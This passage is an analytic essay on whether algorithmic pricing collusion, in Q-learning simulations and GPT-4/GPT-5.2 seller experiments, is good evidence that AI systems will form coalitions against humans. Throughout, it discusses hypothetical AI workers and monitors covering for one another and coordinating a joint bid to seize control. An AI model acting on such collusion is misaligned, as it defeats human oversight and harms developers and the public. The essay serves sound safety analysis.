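# Why pricing collusion is weak evidence about AI coalitions against humans

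## The two cases, and why repetition keeps prices high

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set and change prices, with a person checking the results occasionally or not at all. Airlines and hotels have priced this way for decades, and online shops later adopted the practice. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of about a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon, and a report that by 2018 the average price there changed every ten minutes. When competing sellers all use such software, prices sometimes settle well above the competitive level, although nobody told the software to cooperate. Pricing collusion means that sellers' algorithms hold prices above that level, whatever the mechanism.

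In a coalition against humans, by contrast, several AI systems act together to take or keep power that people want to hold. Nobody has yet seen such a coalition take power, so any estimate of its likelihood must rest on indirect evidence. Pricing collusion is an obvious source, because researchers have watched learning systems cooperate at other people's expense without being instructed to. How strong this evidence is depends on what kept the prices high and whether the same cause would be present when AI systems could gain power.

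### The inference from prices to power

In the best-known demonstration of pricing collusion, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple trial-and-error learning programs set prices in simulated markets (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). The programs were not told to collude, could not communicate and had no prior knowledge of the market. They still learned to charge well above the competitive level and to answer a rival's price cut with a cut of their own. Economists call this tacit collusion, which parties reach by watching and reacting to each other, without communication or agreement.

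*AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), distinguishes four ways software can be involved in collusion. Rivals may agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the deal, as two online poster sellers did on Amazon. They may feed confidential data into a shared pricing service. They may each run software that reacts so predictably that price cuts stop being worthwhile. Or self-learning systems may arrive at high prices without any human intending it. The poster sellers made the agreement themselves and used software as a tool, so their case has little to do with what AI systems do unprompted. The self-learning route is the relevant one here. The CMA considers it possible but notes that researchers have reached no overall consensus.

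The other case is hypothetical. It involves AI systems built by several companies over a few years. Some of the systems write software and run operations, while others check that work for signs of trouble. A coalition would exist if the systems doing the work and those checking it began to cover for one another. Its most extreme act would be a joint bid, a coordinated attempt to take control that succeeds only if enough systems take part. This would harm the systems' own developers and owners, among others, whereas pricing collusion benefits the algorithms' owners and makes buyers pay more.

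Written out as an argument, the step from prices to power looks like this:

1. Learning systems that nobody told to cooperate, and that could not talk to each other, have cooperated at the expense of outsiders.
2. They did so because cooperating paid each of them better than competing, and that reason is not special to prices.
3. Advanced AI systems would also do better, each by the measure of its own goals, if they acted together against people.
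4. Therefore advanced AI systems will tend to form coalitions against humans.

Pricing research is directly relevant to the opening claim, and it can help establish why the cooperation arose. It provides no evidence about whether AI systems would gain by acting against people, because that depends on what goals the systems end up with, and a pricing program has the goal its owner chose, which is profit.

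AI systems could also form a coalition in a way that hardly resembles a market. To collude, rival sellers must resist the temptation to undercut each other. AI systems that happened to share a goal would face no such temptation and would need no threats to keep them cooperating. Pricing collusion is a model for the harder case, in which the systems cooperate despite partly opposed interests.

Evidence for a hypothesis is weak when we would be about as likely to see it if the hypothesis were false. The strength of each pricing result as evidence therefore depends on how surprising it would be if AI systems never combined against people.

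### Who makes the step

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines AI collusion as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The report applies this definition both to algorithms that set prices and to AI systems that are supposed to oversee other AI systems. Markets are its "quintessential case" of collusion between parties with mixed motives, and its real-world example is a study of German petrol prices. The report then points out that many schemes for keeping advanced AI safe set one system to watch, test or argue against another, and that these schemes fail if the two cooperate. The link between the two topics is conditional: if advanced systems can learn to collude without anyone noticing, these schemes may not be enough.

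Hammond and colleagues are less careful in their introduction, where they cite the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, along with several other works, for the claim that groups of agents could combine or collude to develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single agent has. The pricing simulations give this claim little support, because every program in them pursues the goal it started with. Hammond and colleagues do acknowledge that the vast majority of work on AI collusion is either speculative or set in simple environments, and they call for tests of whether AI systems can collude where safety is at stake.

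*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes a similar inference. It proposes keeping large populations of AI agents inside artificial markets with built-in safeguards. Among the possible failures, it cites Calvano and colleagues' finding that pricing programs can arrive at high prices together just by watching the market, and adds in brackets that the counterpart among AI agents would be "harmful strategies". It gives no argument for this comparison. That is partly excusable, because someone designing safeguards needs to know only that a failure is possible. One clear demonstration can show that, but estimating how likely the failure is requires much more evidence.

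Other papers differ in how far they extend the argument from pricing to AI collusion against humans. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) moves from cartels and price-fixing to collusion among AI agents that could worsen the manipulation or deception of humans. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) stays with markets, using an electricity pricing example in which the harm is that consumers pay too much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also cites the German petrol study.

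Eric Drexler has long argued the opposite. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that collusion becomes harder when there are more parties and when their abilities, knowledge and roles are more diverse and adversarial, and that developers can easily arrange these conditions. He considers the claim that advanced AI systems will inevitably collude unless they have been aligned beforehand ill-founded. Hammond and colleagues reply, in effect, that very few people have checked whether the safety schemes in question withstand collusion.

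One argument for expecting AI coalitions does not depend on pricing data. According to this argument, if several very capable systems would each do better by cooperating than by letting people play them off against one another, they will find a way to cooperate, even one their designers did not foresee. Whether or not it is right, evidence about petrol stations strengthens it only if the same mechanism operates there.

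### The standard market

Nearly all of this research uses a model called Bertrand competition, in which sellers set their prices at the same time and buyers respond. In the simplest version, every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. If one seller charges more than cost, a rival can take the whole market by charging slightly less, so when sellers are identical, the price falls to cost.

Calvano and colleagues chose a gentler rule, logit demand, under which a lower price wins more buyers but never all of them. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, took over the same market and raised the number of sellers from two to four. Seller *i*'s share of the buyers is

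$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{(a-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the seller's price and $a$ is the quality of the product, which Lee sets at 2 for every seller. The last term in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing, whose appeal, $a_0$, is 0. The parameter $\mu$, set at 0.25, measures how different the products seem to buyers. As $\mu$ shrinks towards zero, buyers care about price alone and the model reduces to the plain version. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so a seller earns $(p_i-1)\,q_i$ per round.

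The competitive price is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, or the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' combined profit. From the formula, a seller acting alone does best with a margin over cost of $\mu/(1-q_i)$, because if it raises its price it loses buyers to three rivals as well as to the option of buying nothing. Four sellers raising their prices together lose buyers only to that option, so their best joint margin is $\mu$ divided by the share of people who buy nothing, which is small. With Lee's numbers, the competitive price is 1.331 and the monopoly price is 2.054. At the monopoly price, the share of people who buy nothing rises from under 2 per cent to nearly 24 per cent, and each seller's profit is about two and a half times what it is at the competitive price.

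Researchers usually report where a market falls between the competitive and monopoly levels as a collusion index, with 0 for competitive and 1 for monopoly. They can compute it from profits or from prices, and the results differ. If all four of Lee's sellers charged 1.60, the index would be about 0.51 measured in profit and 0.37 measured in price. Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while the profit index falls.

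### Why nobody undercuts

The monopoly price is not stable on its own. Lee reports that if three sellers charge 2.054 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 while each rival's falls to 0.08. A price near 1.60 would earn the fourth seller even more. The demand formula gives a profit of about 0.355 there, with nearly three fifths of all buyers. The table shows what a seller earns in one round. Its first two rows are Lee's benchmarks, and the others are calculated from the demand formula.

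| What happens | This seller's price | Its share of buyers | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four compete | 1.331 | 24.6% | 0.0815 |
| All four collude | 2.054 | 19.1% | 0.2011 |
| It undercuts three colluding rivals | 1.60 | 59% | 0.355 |
| It keeps colluding while one rival undercuts | 2.054 | 10% | 0.10 |

If the market ran for only one round, each seller could earn 0.355 by cutting its price, so each would cut and the high price would collapse. Repetition changes this because the other sellers can punish a cut in later rounds.

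The simplest way to make high prices profitable to maintain is a trigger strategy. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest kind, the grim trigger. Each seller charges the high price as long as every seller charged it in the previous round, and after any cut switches to the competitive price for good. Whether this keeps prices high depends on how much sellers care about later rounds. The discount factor, $\delta$, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one, taking into account the chance that there is a next round.

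Call the profit from undercutting $D$, the profit from colluding $C$ and the profit from competing $N$. A seller that colludes for ever receives $C$ now, $\delta C$ for the next round, $\delta^2 C$ for the one after, and so on, which adds up to $C/(1-\delta)$. A seller that undercuts receives $D$ once and then $N$ in every later round, which adds up to $D+\delta N/(1-\delta)$. Colluding is at least as good when

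$$\frac{C}{1-\delta}\;\ge\; D+\frac{\delta N}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ gives $C\ge(1-\delta)D+\delta N$, and rearranging gives

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{D-C}{D-N}$$

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating. The denominator is the difference between the cheater's profit in the round when it cheats and the competitive profit it earns in each round afterwards.

In Lee's market, $D$ is 0.355, $C$ is 0.2011 and $N$ is 0.0815. The gain from undercutting, $D - C$, is 0.154 and the later fall, $D - N$, is 0.274, so collusion lasts only if the discount factor is about 0.56 or more. With a factor of 0.9, colluding is worth 2.01 in total and undercutting is worth 1.09, so no firm undercuts. If the factor is 0.5, colluding is worth 0.40 and undercutting 0.44, so collusion breaks down.

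A threshold of 0.56 is very easy to meet. A seller that values future money as highly as present money, and worries only that the market might close, would keep colluding even if the chance of closure after each round were a little over two in five. Real pricing software has far less reason to discount the future. If it changes prices every ten minutes and the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, the discount factor between one price and the next is about 0.999998. Buyers take longer than ten minutes to notice a bargain, so this figure somewhat overstates how easy it is to sustain collusion, but the discount factor could be much lower and still exceed 0.56.

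The punishment doesn't have to last forever. If the sellers return to the high price after two rounds at the competitive one, the threat still deters cheating in this market for any discount factor above about 0.74. A single competitive round is never enough here, because it costs the cheat only 0.12, less than the 0.15 gained by cheating. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations learned a similar strategy, with a finite punishment and a gradual return to the earlier prices.

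The condition is harder to meet with more sellers. For two sellers, the same calculation gives a threshold of only about 0.39. An undercutter with one rival to take customers from gains about 0.07 instead of 0.15, while each round of punishment costs it nearly as much as in the larger market. The condition must also hold for each seller separately, so whether the arrangement survives depends on the least patient one. And a seller can punish only the price cuts it can detect. Keppo and colleagues include impatience and poor information in their model for these reasons, and both make collusion harder to sustain.

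Meeting the condition makes collusion possible but does not guarantee it. Charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. The folk theorem, which Bichler and colleagues summarise, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes between competitive pricing and collusion. The theory therefore does not predict which outcome a given set of learning programs will reach, so people run experiments to find out.

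The derivation applies as much to petrol station owners watching the sign across the road as it does to learning programs, and economists had worked it out for human firms decades before anyone tried it on programs. We should expect a program that is competent at maximising long-run profit in a repeated market to set high prices, whether or not future AI systems would ever join forces against people.

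### When the sellers know the last round

The argument so far assumes that the sellers never know which round will be the last. Suppose instead that all four know the market closes after round ten. Sellers kept the price high because undercutting would lose them 0.12 in each later round (0.2011 less 0.0815). No round follows round ten, so each seller undercuts then, and prices fall to 1.331.

The sellers can all foresee this in round nine. Round ten will be competitive whatever they do, so keeping the price high in round nine brings no later benefit, and they undercut each other then too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round, so the sellers never charge the high price, however patient they are.

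Experimenters design their games to avoid a known final round. Calvano and colleagues use a game with no final round. Lee tells the language models that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds. A game that could continue after any round works like an endless one with a somewhat lower discount factor.

The unravelling also requires players to count rounds, reason backwards, and expect the others to do the same. The programs in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues could not do this, because they based their prices only on recent prices and had no record of the round number. Announcing a closing date would have made no difference to them. In this case a cleverer seller might cooperate less than a simple one, which is a reason to doubt that collusion among basic programs shows the minimum to expect from advanced systems.

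### Five differences to test

The colluding programs are simple. They record which prices have been profitable, but do not model their rivals as agents with plans. A coalition against humans would need planning, and probably concealment. More capable systems could be better at finding ways to cooperate, or better at recognizing when cooperation is not in their interest, and the pricing model cannot show which. Experiments with language models as sellers are closer to the coalition case, but still differ from it.

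The sellers are also usually alike. In Calvano and colleagues' baseline market, two identical firms run the same program, and Keppo and colleagues observe that studies in this field typically assume identical or nearly identical agents. A broad AI coalition would require cooperation among systems that differ in maker, method, goals, patience or information. However, AI agents outside laboratory markets can also be alike. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be copies of a single underlying model, and Lee finds that mixing models from different makers does not by itself reduce pricing collusion.

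Every calculation above depends on repetition, because a seller that cheats meets the same rivals in the next round. A joint bid for power by AI systems would happen once, or at most a few times, and if it succeeded, the participants might never need one another's cooperation again. The unravelling argument suggests that such a coalition would struggle to hold together, although systems that deal with each other daily before the bid do have a repeated relationship of a sort.

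The model represents buyers as an equation. They can switch to another seller or go without, but they cannot bring in a new supplier, complain to a regulator or rewrite the sellers' software. People facing a coalition of AI systems could take all these kinds of countermeasures, including retraining the systems or shutting them down, and they would have far stronger reasons to do so than someone overpaying for petrol.

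Finally, the colluders risk very little. A seller that holds the high price while one rival undercuts it earns 0.10 that round, still more than the 0.08 it would have made by competing all along. Even if all three rivals dropped to the competitive price at once, it would still make about 0.02, and it could change its price in the next round. By contrast, an AI system that joined a bid for power and found that too few others had joined could expect its developers to retrain it or switch it off.

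## Simulations of simple learning algorithms that set prices

The pricing programs in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The table holds everything a program has learned, so researchers can work out exactly what it would do in any situation, which they cannot do with a human manager. Researchers who have studied the programs closely still disagree about why the prices stay high.

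### Q-learning with two sellers

Each seller chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price. Demand follows the logit rule described earlier, but with two sellers instead of four, the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Each program stores only the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the last round, and there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs. For each pair, the table has 15 cells, one for every price the program could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells in all. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, with later rounds discounted, that will follow from charging that price now.

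In each round the program goes to the row for the current situation and usually charges the price with the highest number. Then it corrects the one cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit earned and $s'$ the new situation. The learning rate $\alpha$, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The discount factor $\delta$ is 0.95. The last term is the highest number in the row for the new situation, so the estimate includes both the immediate profit from a price and the later profit it leads to.

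Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78, and keeping that price is worth about 6.45 to each of them. Suppose also that the cell for cutting the price to 1.62 currently holds 6.50, so a cut looks slightly better. The program cuts its price and earns 0.35, instead of the 0.32 it would have earned by keeping it. But the best cell for the new situation holds only 6.00, perhaps because the rival has usually responded with low prices. This round therefore gives an estimate of 0.35 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.05 for the cut, and the cell moves 15 per cent of the way towards it, to 6.43. That is below 6.45, so the next time both sellers are at 1.78, the program keeps its price.

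In this way, a table can come to discourage price cuts without representing the rival as a seller with its own aims. The rival's behaviour affects the table only through what has tended to follow each pricing choice.

A program that always charged the price that looked best might never try the others, so at first it picks prices at random. The probability of a random choice then falls as $e^{-\beta t}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $\beta$ is four millionths in the main experiment. It is about 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds, 14 per cent after 500,000 and less than 2 per cent after a million. The program visits each cell about 20 times through random choice alone.

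### How high the prices went

Calvano and colleagues ran each market 1,000 times and stopped a run once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Nearly every run reached that point. With learning and exploration settings in the middle of the range they tried, it took 850,000 rounds on average. A computer finishes a run in seconds, but at one price an hour it would take 97 years. Profits began to rise long before a run ended.

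In the main experiment the collusion index, measured in profit, was 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, so the result does not depend on a particular choice of these settings. In 28 per cent of runs both sellers settled on the same constant price, in 37 per cent they settled on different constant prices, and in the rest prices cycled, usually over two rounds.

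Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in one respect at a time:

| Market | Collusion index (profit) |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 0.71 |
| Two sellers, large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller entering and leaving at random | below 0.60 |

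Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but apparently less than in older laboratory experiments with people, where it was rare with three sellers and almost unknown with four. Some of the weakening occurred because learning was harder with more sellers. With four sellers, the table has more than 750,000 cells. Three sellers reached about 0.75 when the programs had more time to explore.

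The result for unequal costs is more interesting for the question of coalitions, because economists generally expect inequality to hinder tacit collusion. The seller with lower costs would have had 72 per cent of the market under competition. The programs still colluded, and they divided the gain in favour of the less efficient firm, which by itself reduces the total gain. However, the unequal firms were running the same program, and Calvano and colleagues suspect that coordination is easier among programs of the same class.

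When the programs had no memory of past prices, or gave little weight to later rounds, prices fell nearly to the competitive level. With a discount factor of 0.35, the index was 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from the gaps between the 15 available prices. This is good evidence that the high prices in this market depend on memory and patience, as the discount-factor condition for collusion requires.

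### The forced price cut

Prices can also be high because a program has failed to learn that undercutting its rivals is profitable. Many economists do not count that as collusion, which in their usage requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it profitable for each seller to keep its price high.

Calvano and colleagues tested for such a scheme after the programs had settled down. They cut one seller's price for one round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round, then let both programs carry on as they had learned to. The other seller cut its own price in the next round, and in most cases both prices were back at their original levels within five to seven rounds. The forced cut left the seller that made it worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases, and on average it reduced that seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent.

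Calvano and colleagues also tried small price cuts. After these, both sellers lowered their prices further in the next round before raising them again. The researchers argue that this overshooting makes sense as part of a punishment but would be unlikely if the system were drifting mechanically back to its resting point.

### Whether it was punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, each trained for two million rounds. Their pairs reached an index of 0.67 measured in price. That is no weaker than the original result, because the same prices can score lower in price than in profit. Two sellers who both charge 1.78, for example, score 0.68 in price and 0.87 in profit. The forced price cut also had much the same effect as before. The rival's price fell in 99 per cent of pairs, and the cut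 was unprofitable in 92 per cent.

With learning switched off, they also forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival's price fell, to about 1.51 on average, and then prices returned to their old level. Cutting a price in response to a rival's increase has no obvious use in protecting a cartel. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same reaction in the same market.

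The system's small size explains this. Once learning stops, each of the 225 pairs of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually settle at a point or in a cycle. In 89 per cent of the trained pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led to the same point or cycle. Prices in such a market return after any disturbance, so their return is not evidence that the programs have recognised a betrayal. Calvano and colleagues had also found that every situation led back to the usual prices in 92 per cent of their runs, but they took this to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

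Prices also need not return smoothly after a forced change, which weakens the argument from overshooting. When one algorithm's price was forced up, its rival's price oddly fell to 1.51, even though neither algorithm had undercut the other.

The reaction to a price rise is not decisive, though, because even a textbook trigger strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept. The more important test is whether cheating is profitable. They therefore calculated the most profitable plan for each program with its partner's strategy held fixed and no limit on the number of rounds. On average, the best plan was 17.5 per cent more profitable than the program's actual behaviour. At least one seller had something to gain in all but one of the 1,024 pairs.

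This seems to conflict with the original study, which reported that about half its runs ended in an equilibrium and that the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two studies measured different things. In their reading, the earlier study measured whether a seller could gain by changing its usual price for one step and then returning to its learned behaviour. Their own measure lets a seller change its price, see how the rival responds, and keep exploiting it. Large parts of each program's table are barely trained because the programs seldom visit them once exploration fades, so it would not be surprising if a clever opponent could lead a program into poor pricing choices there.

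Training length accounts for part of the gap. With five more pairs trained under the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4 per cent. Five pairs is a small sample, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a gain of about that size is substantial.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) gives some support to Calvano and colleagues' reading, because it suggests that more advanced programs can sometimes learn punishments that work. It replaced the table with neural networks, which apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices. These programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years at one price an hour. In 36 per cent of simulations, they had learned punishments that made a one-round departure unprofitable. In the rest, the profitable departures typically gained only hundredths of a per cent. But these figures also cover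 only departures that last one round, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso object that a competent cheat would continue for longer.

The table-based programs' reactions discourage a brief price cut, but they would probably not deter a rival that could plan several rounds ahead.

### High prices without threats

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose work Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise, also produced high prices in simulations where punishment could not be the cause, because the sellers considered only the current round. Prices ended up high when a program updated only its estimate for the price it had just charged. They fell to the competitive level when it also calculated what every other price would have earned in that round and updated all its estimates. The high prices arose because the programs had failed to learn about prices they had not tried.

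Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs of Asker and colleagues explored mechanically, and they reaffirm that programs exploring at random learn genuine collusion. This may well limit how far the finding of Asker and colleagues extends, but it does not answer Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, whose programs explored at random.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how programs that have no memory and make no threats can keep each other's prices up. In the two-seller market with only the competitive and monopoly prices allowed, each seller earns 0.34 a round if both charge the high price and 0.22 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns 0.37 and the other earns 0.12. The low price therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the other seller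 charges. Each program keeps only two estimates, one for each price.

While both programs charge the high price, each estimates that it earns about 0.34. Occasionally one tries the low price, earns 0.37, and raises its estimate for that price, until it eventually switches. Its rival now earns only 0.12 and soon switches too. Both then earn 0.22, and their estimates for the low price fall. Their estimates for the high price change much more slowly because they rarely try it, so they stay near 0.34. Before long, the low-price estimates fall below the high-price ones, and both programs return to the high price.

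Each program mistakenly compares charging a high price against a high-priced rival with charging a low price against a low-priced rival. Banchio and Mantegazza call the resulting link between the programs spontaneous coupling. The programs experiment independently, but their errors are correlated because each one's profit depends on both prices. The effect disappears if a program updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed, which also explains why prices fell when Asker and colleagues' programs learned about prices they hadn't tried.

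Coupling probably does not fully explain the index of 0.85, since Calvano and colleagues' programs priced almost competitively when they had no memory. But memory does not guarantee that punishment is what keeps prices high. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learning sellers that remember the last round can get stuck at a high price because they never tried undercutting while they were experimenting. The proof establishes only that this has some positive probability, and the same argument shows that sellers can get stuck at the competitive price. They also give conditions under which the learned table amounts to a real trigger strategy, so their results are compatible with both sides of the dispute.

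In all these cases someone is making a mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise without threats or mistakes. One seller first installs a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run does at least as well as the best single price it could have stuck to. The second seller then picks a fixed mix of prices and ignores everything the first one does. If it chooses this mix even moderately well, both sellers end up with a substantial share of monopoly revenue. The second seller cannot be threatening a rival it ignores. This general result assumes that the second seller chooses its mix after the first has committed to its algorithm. For some no-regret algorithms, neither seller could do better by changing its method, even when both choose their methods at the same time.

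### New partners

A coalition against humans would probably include systems that had not trained together. The closest equivalent in the pricing literature is the rematching test, which pairs a trained program with a partner it did not train with.

Calvano and colleagues took pricing programs whose behavior had settled, gave them new partners, and let them keep learning without random exploration. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, and the researchers concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific". Profits then rose again, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs had needed, at a somewhat lower level of profit. Turning exploration back on restored the original level.

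Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept learning switched off, so their results show how programs behave with a new partner before they can adapt. Across 2,000 random matchings, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. If both sellers steadily charged the price corresponding to 0.13, their profit index would be a little over 0.2, so the two studies agree about the initial drop. Programs did no better when their original pairs had settled on the same price. Agreeing on the price is evidently not enough, because the rest of each program's table fits only the partner it learned with.

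They also paired the programs with a scripted rival that would charge the high price until someone undercut it and then compete for ever. Although this rival was easy to cooperate with, 77 per cent of the programs undercut it within four rounds. This is fairly strong evidence that the programs cooperate badly with strangers, but weak evidence about whether punishment worked between the original partners, because the programs had never met such a rival in training.

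Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had found the same breakdown in a version with 20 prices. When they paired programs from training runs that differed only in their random starting points, the programs went back, on average, to competitive pricing. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a learning system picks up peculiarities of its training conditions that do not hold elsewhere, in this case the peculiarities of the partner it trained with.

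They also found that when each program was given only its own last price, and not its rival's, it learned simpler patterns, and in some versions of the market these sustained collusion with new partners too. A program without access to its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, so the collusion that carried over to new partners involved no enforcement.

Someone has to impose that restriction on both programs, and Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should worry mainly about firms coordinating the design of their software. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, reach a similar view by treating the choice of settings as a game between the designers. They simulated a million combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. When each designer chose the best settings for its own firm, prices ended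 only slightly above the competitive level. Strong collusion required the two designers to choose jointly. However, their markets lasted only 40,000 rounds, and they counted profits during learning in full, which penalises the long experimentation that Calvano and colleagues allowed.

If this is right, much of the coordination in the simulations came from the experimenters, who gave both sellers the same method and settings. AI developers might unintentionally create similar coordination by building their systems in similar ways. Similar design was not enough in the rematching tests, where programs with identical settings failed to cooperate because they came from different training runs. But those tests did not pair copies of a single trained program, and many AI agents are copies of one model.

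### Cooperating with strangers

A group of AI systems planning to act against people would have to judge correctly, with little practice, which other systems were willing to join and what they would do. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, lists understanding other algorithms, communicating with them and making credible commitments among the obstacles to cooperation between AI systems, and objects that simple simulated markets hide many of the difficulties. Communication is much less of an obstacle for language models, but the table-based programs reached high prices without overcoming any of these obstacles. They had no model of the rival, and in some of the simulations they had no memory and did not give any weight to the future. We would expect the same results whether or not advanced systems could plan well with strangers, so the results are very weak evidence about that ability.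 A 3,375-cell table's failure to cooperate with a new partner is also no reason to think that a much more capable system would fail.

Buyers lose as much money to two pricing programs that reach high prices by accident as to two that enforce them. Some other harms could also come about unplanned. For example, AI systems that work together every day could fall into habits that suit them and hurt people. But a bid for power would have to succeed against people who were trying to stop it, and it is hard to see how AI systems could do that by accident.

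The recovery after rematching is a better reply, because it shows that programs can learn to cooperate with a new partner, and faster than they learned the first time. They still needed tens of thousands of rounds of setting prices against each other, losing a little profit with each mistake. Eschenbaum and colleagues, who also saw collusion return with further learning, doubt that firms could afford this in an actual market. AI systems that constantly deal with one another might get that much practice on matters where mistakes do little harm. They could not practise a joint bid for power in the same way, because a failed first attempt would probably prevent any more.

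## Experiments with language models as sellers

The table-based programs started with no information about markets, and the cooperation they learned worked only with the partner they had learned it with. Before a large language model sets its first price, it has been trained to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, including text about cartels and price wars. It can also write down what it plans to do next. This may let it cooperate quickly, and with sellers unlike itself.

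### Selling by written instruction

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used language models as the sellers in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues. They first tested five models, each as the only seller in a market. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 settled on the most profitable price, so they used GPT-4 for both sellers in the main experiment, which ran for 300 rounds.

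Before each round, each agent received a written prompt containing the goal of maximising long-run profit, the cost per unit, both sellers' prices for up to 100 past rounds, and the agent's own sales and profits. The prompt also included the agent's notes from the previous round, because a model otherwise carries nothing over between rounds. The agent then explained its reasoning, rewrote its notes and set a price.

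Fish and colleagues did not tell the agents how demand worked or that the rival was software, and they did not mention retaliation or price wars in the prompt. The agents could communicate only through their prices. They still reached prices well above the competitive level within the 300 rounds. At one price an hour, that would take less than two weeks, compared with 97 years for the table-based programs.

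A practical objection to the earlier simulations is that no firm would tolerate such long and costly learning. The experiments with language models answer that objection. But the models had already done most of their learning from text that people wrote, so the claim that nobody taught them to cooperate is weaker than it was for a program that started with no prior learning.

### What one sentence changes

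Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt that differed only in the sentences after the main goal. In one, they repeated that profit mattered and warned against "actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume. They ran each version 21 times.

Both wordings produced high prices, but prices were much higher with the profit wording. They occasionally exceeded the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. With the sales wording, the average price was 1.69, and the profits Fish and colleagues report give a collusion index of about 0.55. The sales wording mentioned that pricing below the competitor sells more, but agents with the profit wording had this information too. When the researchers asked whether a lower price than the competitor's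 would sell more, agents of both kinds answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials.

In an auction experiment, a similar change had an even larger effect. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. When the prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, each agent made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value. When the reminder was instead that higher bids win more often, the average profit was 0.6 per cent, so there was almost no collusion.

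One sentence in the prompt can halve or remove a model's tendency to collude, so that tendency is a poor guide to what the same model would do in an unrelated situation. Sellers would also find it hard to control, because nobody reading the two pricing prompts would guess which one makes buyers pay more.

The tendency to collude also appears in a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model, using the profit wording and setting the model to reason at length before answering. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the collusion index, measured in profit, was about 0.43. With the same wording, GPT-4 had earned close to the monopoly profit. One newer model is too few to establish a trend, but this result gives no sign that collusion rises steadily with ability.

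### Plans to avoid a price war

Unlike a table of 3,375 numbers, language models write down reasons, and Fish and colleagues searched these for a cause of the high prices. They split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and most came from agents given the profit wording.

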